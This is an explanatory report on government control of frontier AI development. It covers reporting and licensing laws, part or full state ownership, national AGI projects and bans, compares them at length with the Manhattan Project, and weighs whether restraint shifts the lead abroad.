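# Government control of AI development: national projects, nationalisation, bans on large models, and whether they shift the lead abroad

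## What forms of government control over AI are being proposed?

Government control of AI development means state power over who builds the most capable AI systems, how they build them, and whether anyone may build them at all. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models. A few companies, the frontier labs, build nearly all of them; the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several labs aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across all or nearly all intellectual tasks. Some also aim for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human performance across nearly all domains. Proposals for control range from requiring accident reports to state ownership of the labs. Others would ban the most advanced models.

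### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a program combines with a user's question to compute an answer. The numbers start out random. During training, the lab's computers feed the model trillions of words of text and code, measure how wrong its prediction of each next word was, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. In a further stage, the model attempts problems, for example in programming or mathematics, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct solutions. Staff then test the model. Before offering it to customers, they often use it inside the company, where it may help to write its successor.

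Training and running AI requires computing power, or compute, which depends on chips, data centres and electricity. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the operations each can do per second, the share of that speed the run achieves, and the length of the run in seconds. For example, 100,000 chips capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, working at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Lawmakers can set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI transparency, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, which the run in this example would exceed.

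Governments can control some inputs to AI development much more easily than others. Chips are probably the easiest, since few firms can make the advanced ones and customs officers can stop shipments. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that frontier projects are probably easy to observe today because training takes many thousands of these chips, but that this could change. Data centres need land, permits and grid connections, which public authorities can grant or withhold. Private capital pays for most of this, and governments can tax that capital, add to it or restrict its sources.

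People and ideas are harder to control. A government can demand security clearances, but it cannot easily make a researcher do good work, and methods spread through papers and staff who change jobs. A trained model's weights are a file that a thief can copy. Some developers release the weights for anyone to download and run, and no government can recall these open-weight models afterwards. Even if a model stays on its owner's servers, others can copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training a weaker model on its outputs.

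### Six forms of control, weakest first

The table sets out who owns the labs under each form and what the state gets to decide.

| Form of control | Owner of the labs | What the state decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and testing | Private investors | Nothing directly, but it learns what the labs are building |
| Permission before release | Private investors | Whether a finished model may go into use |
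| Directed use | Private investors | Which public work the labs do, and who gets chips and power first |
| Part ownership | Investors and the state | Whatever its votes can carry or block |
| Full ownership | The state | Everything an owner decides |
| Single national project | Either | What the country's whole frontier effort builds |

Some reporting is already required by law. SB 53 obliges the largest AI companies to publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Federal testing has been formally voluntary. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* explains that an executive order of June 2026 created a 30-day pathway for labs to give the government access to a model before release, and expressly avoided a licensing regime. CBS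 News's *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House finalised the testing framework in August but did not publish it. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would have the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), track how far AI systems can develop their own successors. None of these measures stops a lab from building or releasing a model, but they provide information that any stronger control would need. A government that learns of a major training run too late has a reason to demand more control, and The Cairo Review lists such a loss of visibility among four triggers that could push Washington towards it.

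*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so a lab could finish a model and be unable to sell it if the regulator did not respond. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external use. Testing before internal use matters because a model can bring a lab considerable value and risk even if it is never sold. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs,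 2026) adds civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency power would start almost at once, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months, which is a long time in this field.

The US government already does some of what the bills propose. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the Trump administration's unpublished framework a de facto licensing system, and Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. The line between voluntary testing and required permission is therefore already blurred in the United States, regardless of the June order's wording.

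Directed use goes further because the state asks for particular work. It covers secret development for the armed forces or intelligence agencies, government allocation of computing capacity, and priority access to chips and power. This is the core of what writers call soft nationalisation, in which the state gains more control over companies that remain privately owned, much like arms manufacturers. The Cairo Review judges that soft nationalisation is under way in the United States and that outright seizure is an option for a crisis. The claim about seizure is a forecast, but the obstacles the Review cites are real. A takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and constitutional law that no one could settle quickly.

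Part ownership has unusually broad support, perhaps because people mean different things by it. Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill in June 2026 that would levy a one-time tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). A public fund would end up with half of each leading company. Seven board members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the fund, and Sanders wants it to use its voting shares against developments that harm the public, such as widespread job loss. President Trump has also spoken of government stakes, with the American public as "a partner", and OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund of its own. Those two ideas are mainly about sharing the money. The table ranks part ownership above licensing laws by strength of control,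 but that order holds only if the state uses its shares to influence company decisions. A stake without votes gives the state dividends but less control than a licensing law does.

Nationalisation in the strict sense means that the state takes full ownership of a company. The journalist Spencer Ackerman calls for this in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), arguing that oligarchs should not hold something he compares to a weapon of mass destruction. Some readers thought he wanted a public bailout of the companies, and he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he meant expropriation. Adam Thierer opposes both state ownership and central management in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that every major technological revolution brings the same demand for political control in the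 name of safety, security, jobs or shared wealth. That may well be true historically, but it does not settle whether the demand is mistaken in this case.

A national project is a single AI development programme under a government's direction, whoever owns the companies in it. This differs from nationalisation, since a state could own three labs and let them compete, or run one project through contracts with private firms. A single project gives a government the most control because it decides for the country's whole frontier effort at once, with no domestic rival left to do otherwise. In the version that Barnett and Scher examine, the United States races to build advanced AI and then uses it to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide.

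These categories fit the United States better than China. The Chinese government can already shape its labs through party channels, model registration, data rules, procurement and the allocation of compute, so it has less need to take formal ownership of them. The Cairo Review calls this kind of influence "state steering".

### How a ban differs from a takeover

All six forms allow frontier models to be built but change who controls the work, whereas a ban stops it. Under a ban, labs keep their shareholders, staff and existing products but lose the right to do the prohibited work. The government needs a definition of what it forbids, a way to detect breaches and a penalty that people fear, rather than the managers, researchers and budget it would need to take over a lab.

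Actual proposals combine bans with licensing. According to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), the bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026 would permanently prohibit superintelligence, pause the most advanced development until new rules exist, and then require federal approval for deployment. Licensing can also become a ban if the regulator never grants approval. Rules under the SAFE AI Act could also come close to a ban. The act would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to maintain set levels of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to forbid fully automated AI research.

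If a ban on AI development applies to companies but not to the state, it gives the state a monopoly and belongs in the same category as a government takeover.

Bans also differ in how many countries they bind. A unilateral restriction limits one country's own developers, whatever other countries do. An international ban needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. Barnett and Scher split an international ban into two steps. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI work, and could later use it for a worldwide halt. Someone can support building the Off Switch while being undecided about a halt.

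### Three aims that share the same instruments

People who want the state to step in do not all want the same outcome. Some want their country to win a race, usually against China, and look to government for money, secrecy and speed. Others want developers to build more carefully. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, chief executives among them, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. It asked the US government, as the Office of Rep. Whitesides relates, to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They were asking for the ability to set the speed, which falls well short of asking for a stop. A third group does not want the thing built at all, or not until the science is far better. Barnett and Scher belong here; they think the necessary understanding could take decades. (Sanders's fund and Ackerman's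 confiscation have a further motive, the distribution of wealth and power, which is compatible with any of the three.)

The same form of government control can serve different aims. A government that wants to win the AI race could use a register of every large cluster of AI chips to find spare capacity and direct it to a favoured project. A cautious regulator could use the register to learn which training runs to inspect, and the enforcers of a halt would need it to know what to switch off. A national project could likewise pool resources to develop AI faster, or it could remove the domestic competition that makes each lab afraid to slow down. Barnett and Scher expect faster development. They rate a US national project as high-risk for loss of control over AI, war and lasting authoritarian rule. They rate a coordinated halt as low-risk for the first two and middling for the third. These are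 the judgements of two researchers who favour a halt, but they show how differently two policies can be rated when both call for strong state power over compute.

The ambiguity also has consequences abroad. The Cairo Review criticises Anthropic for combining the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety governance with the claim that the United States should keep a decisive advantage over China. When American officials describe the technology as more dangerous, they strengthen their case for denying it to China, but they also give Beijing more reason to treat American labs as part of a national-security project. Other countries can then see a safety rule as a move in the race, even if its drafters did not intend it that way.

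### The debate so far and the displacement objection

The public debate is recent. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an essay forecasting a government AGI project, and that November a congressional commission on China recommended that Congress fund one. Open disputes between the government and the labs followed in 2026. The Pentagon and Anthropic clashed early in the year, and in a June dispute over new releases, officials asked OpenAI to hold back a model (NBC Palm Springs, *White House Requests OpenAI Restrict Release of New GPT 5.6 Model*, 2026). Sanders published his ownership bill that month and announced the ban with Casar in September. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The SAFE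 outline came out on 19 November, and the draft text and the MONITOR Act followed in early December.

Nearly all of these proposals face the objection that a country that restrains its own developers will only cause displacement, meaning that the restricted work, or leadership in it, moves to places without the restriction. If developers there are less careful, the country has given up its influence without making the world safer.

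The objection that government control shifts the lead abroad applies differently to a takeover than to a ban. A takeover may speed up the work, since a government can pool chips, money and staff now split among rival labs, and in that case it would not push development abroad. It could still do so if the state manages the work poorly. The Cairo Review raises this possibility for China, where a nationalised lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind despite privileged access to state compute. Even the milder controls may shift some of the lead abroad, because customers who fear sudden intervention from Washington have a reason to prefer open-weight models, particularly Chinese ones.

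A ban threatens a country's lead more directly, because it is meant to stop the work. A country's lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. If the leader stops and the follower keeps its pace, a six-month lead is gone in six months.

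## What did the Manhattan Project do, and how far does AI resemble it?

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. People who want a government to direct AI development often cite it as the precedent. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The project's history shows how much a state can speed up a technology by concentrating money and people on it, and how long the resulting lead can last.

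### How the project worked

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, in which a neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom such as uranium. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission in December 1938 and published the result almost at once. By the spring of 1939, physicists in several countries had realised that a bomb might be possible. That August, Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that such bombs were conceivable and that Germany seemed to be supporting the research. Roosevelt approved work on uranium in October because he thought the United States could not let Hitler be the only one with the bomb, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official US Department of Energy history.

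The American bomb programme made little progress for almost three years. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes a badly run committee with few resources, whose head received a British report on the feasibility of a bomb and filed it without showing it to his scientists. The programme spent about $15 million in this period and more than a hundred times as much in the next three years.

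The American bomb programme sped up when fear of Germany was at its height. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that the Germans might drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before American bombs could be ready. Wellerstein (2015) explains in *When did the Allies know there wasn’t a German bomb?* that Compton had no intelligence reports to support this. He assumed that German scientists knew what American ones knew. His fear was probably sincere, but it also helped his case for speeding up his programme.

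The Army took over that summer, and in September it put Leslie Groves, the engineer who had built the Pentagon, in command. Within two days Groves moved to acquire a production site in Tennessee and secured a higher priority for scarce materials. Scientists had dominated the effort until then, but under the Army, Gosling writes, they supported what was mainly a construction project.

The hardest part was making the explosive material. Only 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. It is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers have to separate it by its slightly different mass. The other possible material was plutonium, an artificial element that forms when uranium absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Chemists can then extract it. In May 1942 nobody could tell which method would work, so the programme's leaders recommended pursuing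 four at once. In November they cancelled one, the centrifuge, and decided to take the other three to full scale without pilot plants.

This was fast but expensive. After the war, small teams got centrifuges working with fairly minor design changes, and Ord estimates that they are about 50 times as efficient as the other separation methods. The Manhattan Project, the largest industrial project of its day, had missed this cheaper method, which later made enrichment easier for other countries.

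The state owned the Manhattan Project's plants and everything they produced, but private companies built and ran them under contract. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves wanted the chemical manufacturer DuPont for plutonium because he knew the firm and its manufacturing record was impressive. DuPont's managers resisted, telling him that mass production by 1945 was unlikely even in the best circumstances, but they took the job after he appealed to their patriotism.

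Groves also divided the work into compartments, so most employees knew only their own task. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* reports that congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque in February 1944 while they "remained completely in the dark". The project's cost, which an early estimate had put at about $148 million, had reached $2.2 billion by the end of 1946.

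Ord puts the Manhattan Project's cost at $1.83 billion up to the end of August 1945, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. The project took about 0.4 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP) at its peak in 1944, and in total it cost about as much as nine days of the war. It employed just over 125,000 people in June 1944, almost one in every thousand Americans. Conditions were poor and many workers left, so roughly half a million people worked on it in all. About two-thirds of the spending went on construction. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for only 4 percent of it.

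The first test took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, six and a half years after the discovery of fission and less than three years after Groves took command. In August the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and, three days later, a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

### Why the work went on after the German threat faded

Germany decided against a crash programme in 1942, the same year the Americans started one out of fear of Germany. German leaders judged the bomb too large an effort for the war and thought anyone else was very unlikely to succeed. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German work was making no real progress.

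Wellerstein describes how slowly the Americans accepted this. Groves wrote in January 1944 that he could not treat the British view as final while any evidence pointed the other way. His position was hard to refute, since not seeing a bomb project does not prove that none exists. In February Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told a few members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. In June he spoke of the race in the past tense to some of the same people.

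Better evidence came in November 1944 from the Alsos mission, a team that followed the Allied armies to seize German nuclear papers, equipment and scientists. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit as pointing out that this was eight months before the first American test. Groves seems to have kept his doubts until the Allies captured the German material and staff in spring 1945.

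Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, was the only scientist who left once the race was plainly over. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, then American allies. He published this about forty years later and did not vouch for the exact words. When he asked to leave, security officers produced a dossier that accused him of spying. He refuted it easily, but they forbade him to tell colleagues why he was going, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

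Rotblat later collected the reasons other scientists gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and a few feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. The order that Rotblat keep silent probably mattered too, because it kept his resignation from starting a debate.

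By then the project's purpose had changed. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project* says that secrecy hid the shift from building a deterrent against Germany to building a weapon for first use. The money already spent was also a reason to continue. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told the physicist Leo Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

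Some scientists on the project tried to influence the decision to use the bomb. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under the physicist James Franck sent the War Department the Franck Report, which opposed a surprise attack on Japan and proposed a demonstration in an uninhabited place. The report argued that neither secrecy nor control of uranium could protect the American lead for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack would destroy the trust an international agreement would need. A panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, considered non-lethal demonstrations and reluctantly concluded that none would make Japan surrender. In July, Szilard and 69 others petitioned President Truman, but Byrnes opposed the petition and it never reached Truman. Groves fired many of the signatories.

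These events weaken the idea that a government project stops once the danger that justified it has gone. They do not show that the project was a mistake in 1942, when a German bomb was a reasonable fear. The problem arose later, when the people who knew most about the rival also had the most to gain from continuing the project.

### Soviet spying and the end of the monopoly

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted just over four years. Secrecy had failed long before that. In September 1941 a British official, John Cairncross, passed Moscow a summary of the British report that the Americans had filed away. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. A Soviet estimate put the stolen material at 10,000 typed pages. The censorship itself was also a clue, because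 Soviet scientists noticed that prominent American physicists had stopped publishing.

According to Ord, historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years. If that is right, perfect secrecy would have extended the American monopoly to five or six years. The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most valuable secret anyway, that a bomb was feasible, and the Soviet government expanded its programme at once.

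The Soviet Union lagged mostly because of industrial limits. In 1943 it had only about 20 scientists working on the bomb, and little uranium. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore. Their control slowed the Soviet programme but could not stop it, because low-grade ore is abundant and Soviet forces had captured uranium in Germany. The captured uranium brought forward the first Soviet plutonium reactor by about a year. Ord's dates for the first five nuclear powers show how the gaps changed.

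| Weapon | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 |

The Soviet Union trailed the United States by one year on the fusion bomb, a far more powerful weapon, or by three years if one excludes the 1953 Soviet device, which drew most of its energy from fission. Either way, the lag was shorter than on the first bomb, so an early lead in one generation of the technology did not guarantee the same lead in the next.

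Ord thinks that even an AI lab as secure as Los Alamos would have its key ideas stolen within about two months to two years. This would undermine plans to build powerful AI first and leave most of the safety work until just before it reaches general intelligence, because the lab would have almost no lead left to spend on safety. He concedes that the success of Soviet spying depended on communist sympathisers abroad and may not recur, but he guesses that spying will keep working for those who choose to use it.

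### The Atomic Energy Act and the Baruch Plan

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress gave ownership of nuclear technology to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, which replaced the Manhattan Project. The Act made the government the sole owner of fissile material, the uranium-235 and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and of nearly all the plants that could make it in quantity. Private companies could not build their own power reactors.

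The Act also reversed the usual rule that information is public unless an official classifies it. Information about the design of atomic weapons or the production and use of fissile material was called restricted data, and it was secret until the Commission released it. In principle, this applied even to the ideas of a physicist who had never worked for the government. In the gravest cases, disclosing restricted data with intent to harm the United States carried the death penalty. A similar rule for AI could make a student's improvement to a training method a state secret before she had shown it to anyone.

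Congress later loosened the monopoly, allowing private companies to own and operate reactors under licence from 1954 and to own the fuel from 1964. The state had taken complete control when nuclear technology had almost no commercial use, and it let firms in once it did. To nationalise AI, a government would have to take the technology from firms that already sell it.

The United States meanwhile offered to give up its monopoly on nuclear weapons under certain conditions. In June 1946 its delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan at the United Nations under which an international authority would control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activity. No country could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules, and the United States would surrender its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. A UN commission endorsed the plan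 that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several discuss the failure of the Baruch Plan. Boudreaux and colleagues think the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe also blame Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, domestic politics and too much secrecy. They find that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical" (abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution, *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, 2023).

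The order of concessions seems to matter most. A rival that is behind has little reason to accept inspections while the leader keeps the weapon. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons was more successful, and Boudreaux and colleagues attribute this to timing, because by then each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from preventing more countries from getting nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty over who gives up what first, and it would also need its own means of verification.

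### How AI compares with the bomb

The Manhattan Project had a defined end product, an atomic bomb, and the July 1945 test showed beyond dispute that the engineers had finished. AI has no equivalent moment, because researchers disagree about what would count as AGI, and models improve from one release to the next, each useful in some ways and unreliable in others. The director of a national AI project therefore could not say in advance when it would be over, which makes it harder to set a budget or promise that emergency powers will end.

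The Congressional Research Service compared the Manhattan Project with the Apollo programme and federal energy research. Spending on the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon, also peaked at about 0.4 percent of GDP, and it too had a single goal and the government as its only customer. Federal energy research since the 1970s had several competing goals and had to produce things that private buyers wanted. It cost more in total than either of the other two, and most observers consider it less successful. AI looks more like energy research in its range of goals and its reliance on private buyers, although AI companies have found customers without a state programme.

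AI development most resembles the Manhattan Project in its need for a scarce physical input. Frontier training needs advanced chips, as the bomb needed fissile material. Work that Hatz reviews accepts this parallel but notes two limits. Chips are not radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect, and the nuclear field has no equivalent to publishing a trained model's weights. Another difference is that each bomb uses up its own fissile material, whereas one training run yields a model that can run repeatedly on many other chips.

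In 1942 atomic bombs had no commercial market or private investors, and DuPont had to be persuaded to take part, whereas today's AI labs compete to do the work. Tooze (2026), in *Chartbook 477 Against historic normalization*, considers this the decisive difference. He says AI is driven by greed, junk bonds and financial engineering, and repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. A government that stopped or seized frontier AI would face shareholders, lenders and many customers, whatever its legal powers. If it seized the labs, it would also inherit working laboratories, which General Groves did not have when he took charge of the Manhattan Project.

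Those customers exist because AI is useful for ordinary work. The same model can write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in a power grid. Uranium also has civilian uses, but power station fuel needs further enrichment before it could go into a bomb, so regulators can separate most civilian nuclear work from weapons work by looking at the material. With AI, they would have to look at what people do with the model, or at capabilities that serve both purposes.

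AI is much easier to copy than the atomic bomb was. Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security and took thousands of pages of designs, but their government still needed several years to mine uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium. A thief who copies a frontier model's weights has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's outputs, doesn't require theft. A national AI project would therefore depend more heavily on security than the Manhattan Project did.

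An American national AI project would also start with a smaller lead over its rivals than the Manhattan Project had. The Soviet Union began its serious effort after the Americans were well under way, and Germany never began one. China already has capable AI labs.

### When would AGI be a matter of effort alone?

With enough money, the Manhattan Project could build the bomb quickly because the basic science was ready. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked when the same might be true of AGI. They use the term "runway" for the period when the main theoretical breakthroughs have happened and a massively funded engineering project could build AGI within several years.

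Their argument rests on what they call the surface area of a problem, meaning how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. In 1932 the US government could have spent 40 percent of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because fission hadn't been discovered and nobody would have known what to spend the money on. By 1942 researchers had divided the problem into tasks such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, so extra money went to known uses.

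Levin and Maas describe three possibilities. The field may still be short of the runway, it may already be on it, or there may never be one because a single cheap discovery completes AGI suddenly. They thought the first most likely in 2020. To judge when that changes, they suggest watching six things:

- whether researchers can list the sub-problems that together would yield AGI;
- whether they can predict how much progress a given amount of computing power or data will buy;
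- how far progress depends on capital, which a state can supply, rather than on rare talent;
- whether several approaches to each obstacle can go forward in parallel;
- how quickly experiments give results;
- how labs, investors and governments behave.

Several of these signs have changed since 2020. Developers have measured how prediction errors fall as training grows, and tasks in programming and mathematics give fast feedback because a computer can check the answers. Investors' behaviour has changed most. No AI lab had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding when Levin and Maas wrote, which they took as evidence against a runway. Leading labs now raise tens of billions of dollars in a year. By the paper's test, either the field is on the runway or many people in it believe it is.

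Investment is a weaker signal than it looks, because investors may be paying for products that fall well short of AGI, a motive absent from the bomb project. Governments can also misjudge the timing. Levin and Maas mention the Strategic Computing Initiative, a US military programme that spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 pursuing something like AGI, long before anyone knew how to build it.

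They defined a Manhattan-scale effort as a programme 10 to 100 times larger than existing ones and beyond the means of private firms, and they put 0.4 percent of US GDP at about $80 billion a year. That definition has dated, because the largest technology companies together now spend several times that amount on data centres. A state could hardly multiply today's effort by ten outside a war economy. It could mostly just pool rival labs' resources, which would probably speed up the work by much less than Groves's money did.

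The paper also predicts how states would behave. As long as governments believe that no amount of money would bring AGI soon, they give up little by holding back. Once they believe that a sprint would work, each has a reason to start first, even if neither wants AGI for conquest. Compton reasoned this way in 1942. The Germans looked at much the same physics and decided that the bomb was out of reach, so a government can be wrong to assume that its rival is sprinting, even when a sprint could succeed.

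### Where the analogy misleads, and what its defenders reply

Rebecca Gibbons, writing in the security journal War on the Rocks, thinks nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. She says analysts have neglected three aspects of these analogies: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. She finds the comparison partly useful for command and control. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of a frontier lab can likewise make a decision that might eventually harm millions of people. Many Americans are uneasy about one person holding such power in either case.

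The comparison is misleading about how AI would cause harm. A nuclear launch kills directly and within the hour, whereas a released model does harm later, when some of its many users use it maliciously, for example to attack infrastructure or develop biological weapons. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent of public release. Control over AI would therefore have to cover what happens after the decision to release a model, and a policy that only moved that decision from a chief executive to a president would leave much of the danger in place. Gibbons also wants the US government to have more space and time to deal with these threats, whereas the Manhattan Project was meant to save time.

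Other critics stress that AI is a general-purpose technology and that experts disagree about its risks, while few people doubted the bomb's dangers after Hiroshima. Most of the scholars in Hatz's review therefore reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, although many think it fits AI's military uses. Tooze objects that the comparison is too comforting, because people who invoke the nuclear arms race know that the world survived it and may underestimate how new the present situation is.

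Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases are not closely alike. Nuclear history supplies concepts for thinking about rivalry, such as deterrence. It also offers warnings, which can come from the differences, since it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. The early plans for international nuclear control also make equally ambitious ideas for AI respectable enough to discuss.

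Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, sees the strongest resemblance in the people involved. He finds the bomb scientists' reasons for continuing "eerily similar" to those of AI developers who fear what they are building, and concludes that superintelligence will very probably be built if it is feasible. Rotblat's list of motives supports the comparison, but the conclusion is too strong. The bomb scientists worked under orders during a world war and mostly could not discuss their purpose, whereas AI researchers can argue in public and resign.

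The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) says the project's real lessons are talent and steady research funding, and that China has applied them. The history supports the point about talent. Refugees from Hitler strengthened the American programme and weakened the German one, and Ord treats the supply of elite scientists as a limit that money could not raise. But steady funding better describes the universities that trained those scientists than the project itself, which relied on a sudden, large increase in funding.

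Hatz's defence supports studying the Manhattan Project for warnings better than it supports copying it, because copying does require AI to share the conditions that made the project succeed: a clear goal, ready science, one customer and rivals who had barely started. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, draw a different lesson from eight decades of nuclear governance, that governing the technology at home is both more urgent and harder than creating international frameworks.

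## What would a state-run or state-owned AI project look like?

The main national-security proposals for AI would leave the labs largely in private hands and let the government direct their most advanced work. In the Manhattan Project of the 1940s, the state owned the plants and companies ran them, but most people who call for an AI version do not want to copy that arrangement. Supporters of state ownership mostly worry about who profits from AI and who decides what it is for.

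### Projects meant to beat China

The best-known forecast of a government AI project is in *The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, perhaps after a frightening demonstration of AI or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs. He predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. Under his forecast, the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

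He did not think this required literal nationalisation. He compared it to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and imagined a joint venture between the government, the labs and the cloud companies that supply their compute. The companies could develop civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed.

He thinks the risk of theft alone would justify the project. If China made stealing a superintelligent model its top priority, a private company probably could not keep its spies out. Doing so would require extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring and physical protection of the data centres. He also thinks no chief executive should command what may be the most powerful weapon in existence. Laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the armed forces, whereas the labs' special governance structures failed their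 first test. He argues that competing labs would rush through the riskiest stage, while a merged project could use part of its lead to solve safety problems. A government could also rally allies and enforce limits on other countries' projects.

These reasons support different amounts of state control. Better security needs help from the intelligence agencies but not a merger, and rules about who may command a powerful system could apply to several labs. Only the safety argument depends on having a single project, because rivals find it hard to slow down together.

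Aschenbrenner presents all this mainly as a prediction, and he admits he is not confident a government would run the project well. The dates he predicted have not yet arrived. In early December 2026 the leading labs were still competing, although the Trump administration had begun testing their models before release and had announced its Super Intelligence Force. He also had money at stake, since he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

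Five months after the essay, the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a congressional body, opened its key recommendations with a call for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Despite the name, the tools it lists are for procurement. Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, which could then invest without waiting for each annual budget. The defence secretary would give AI-related goods a DX rating, the highest priority in the federal system for defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before all others, so a chipmaker would have to serve the project ahead of its commercial customers.

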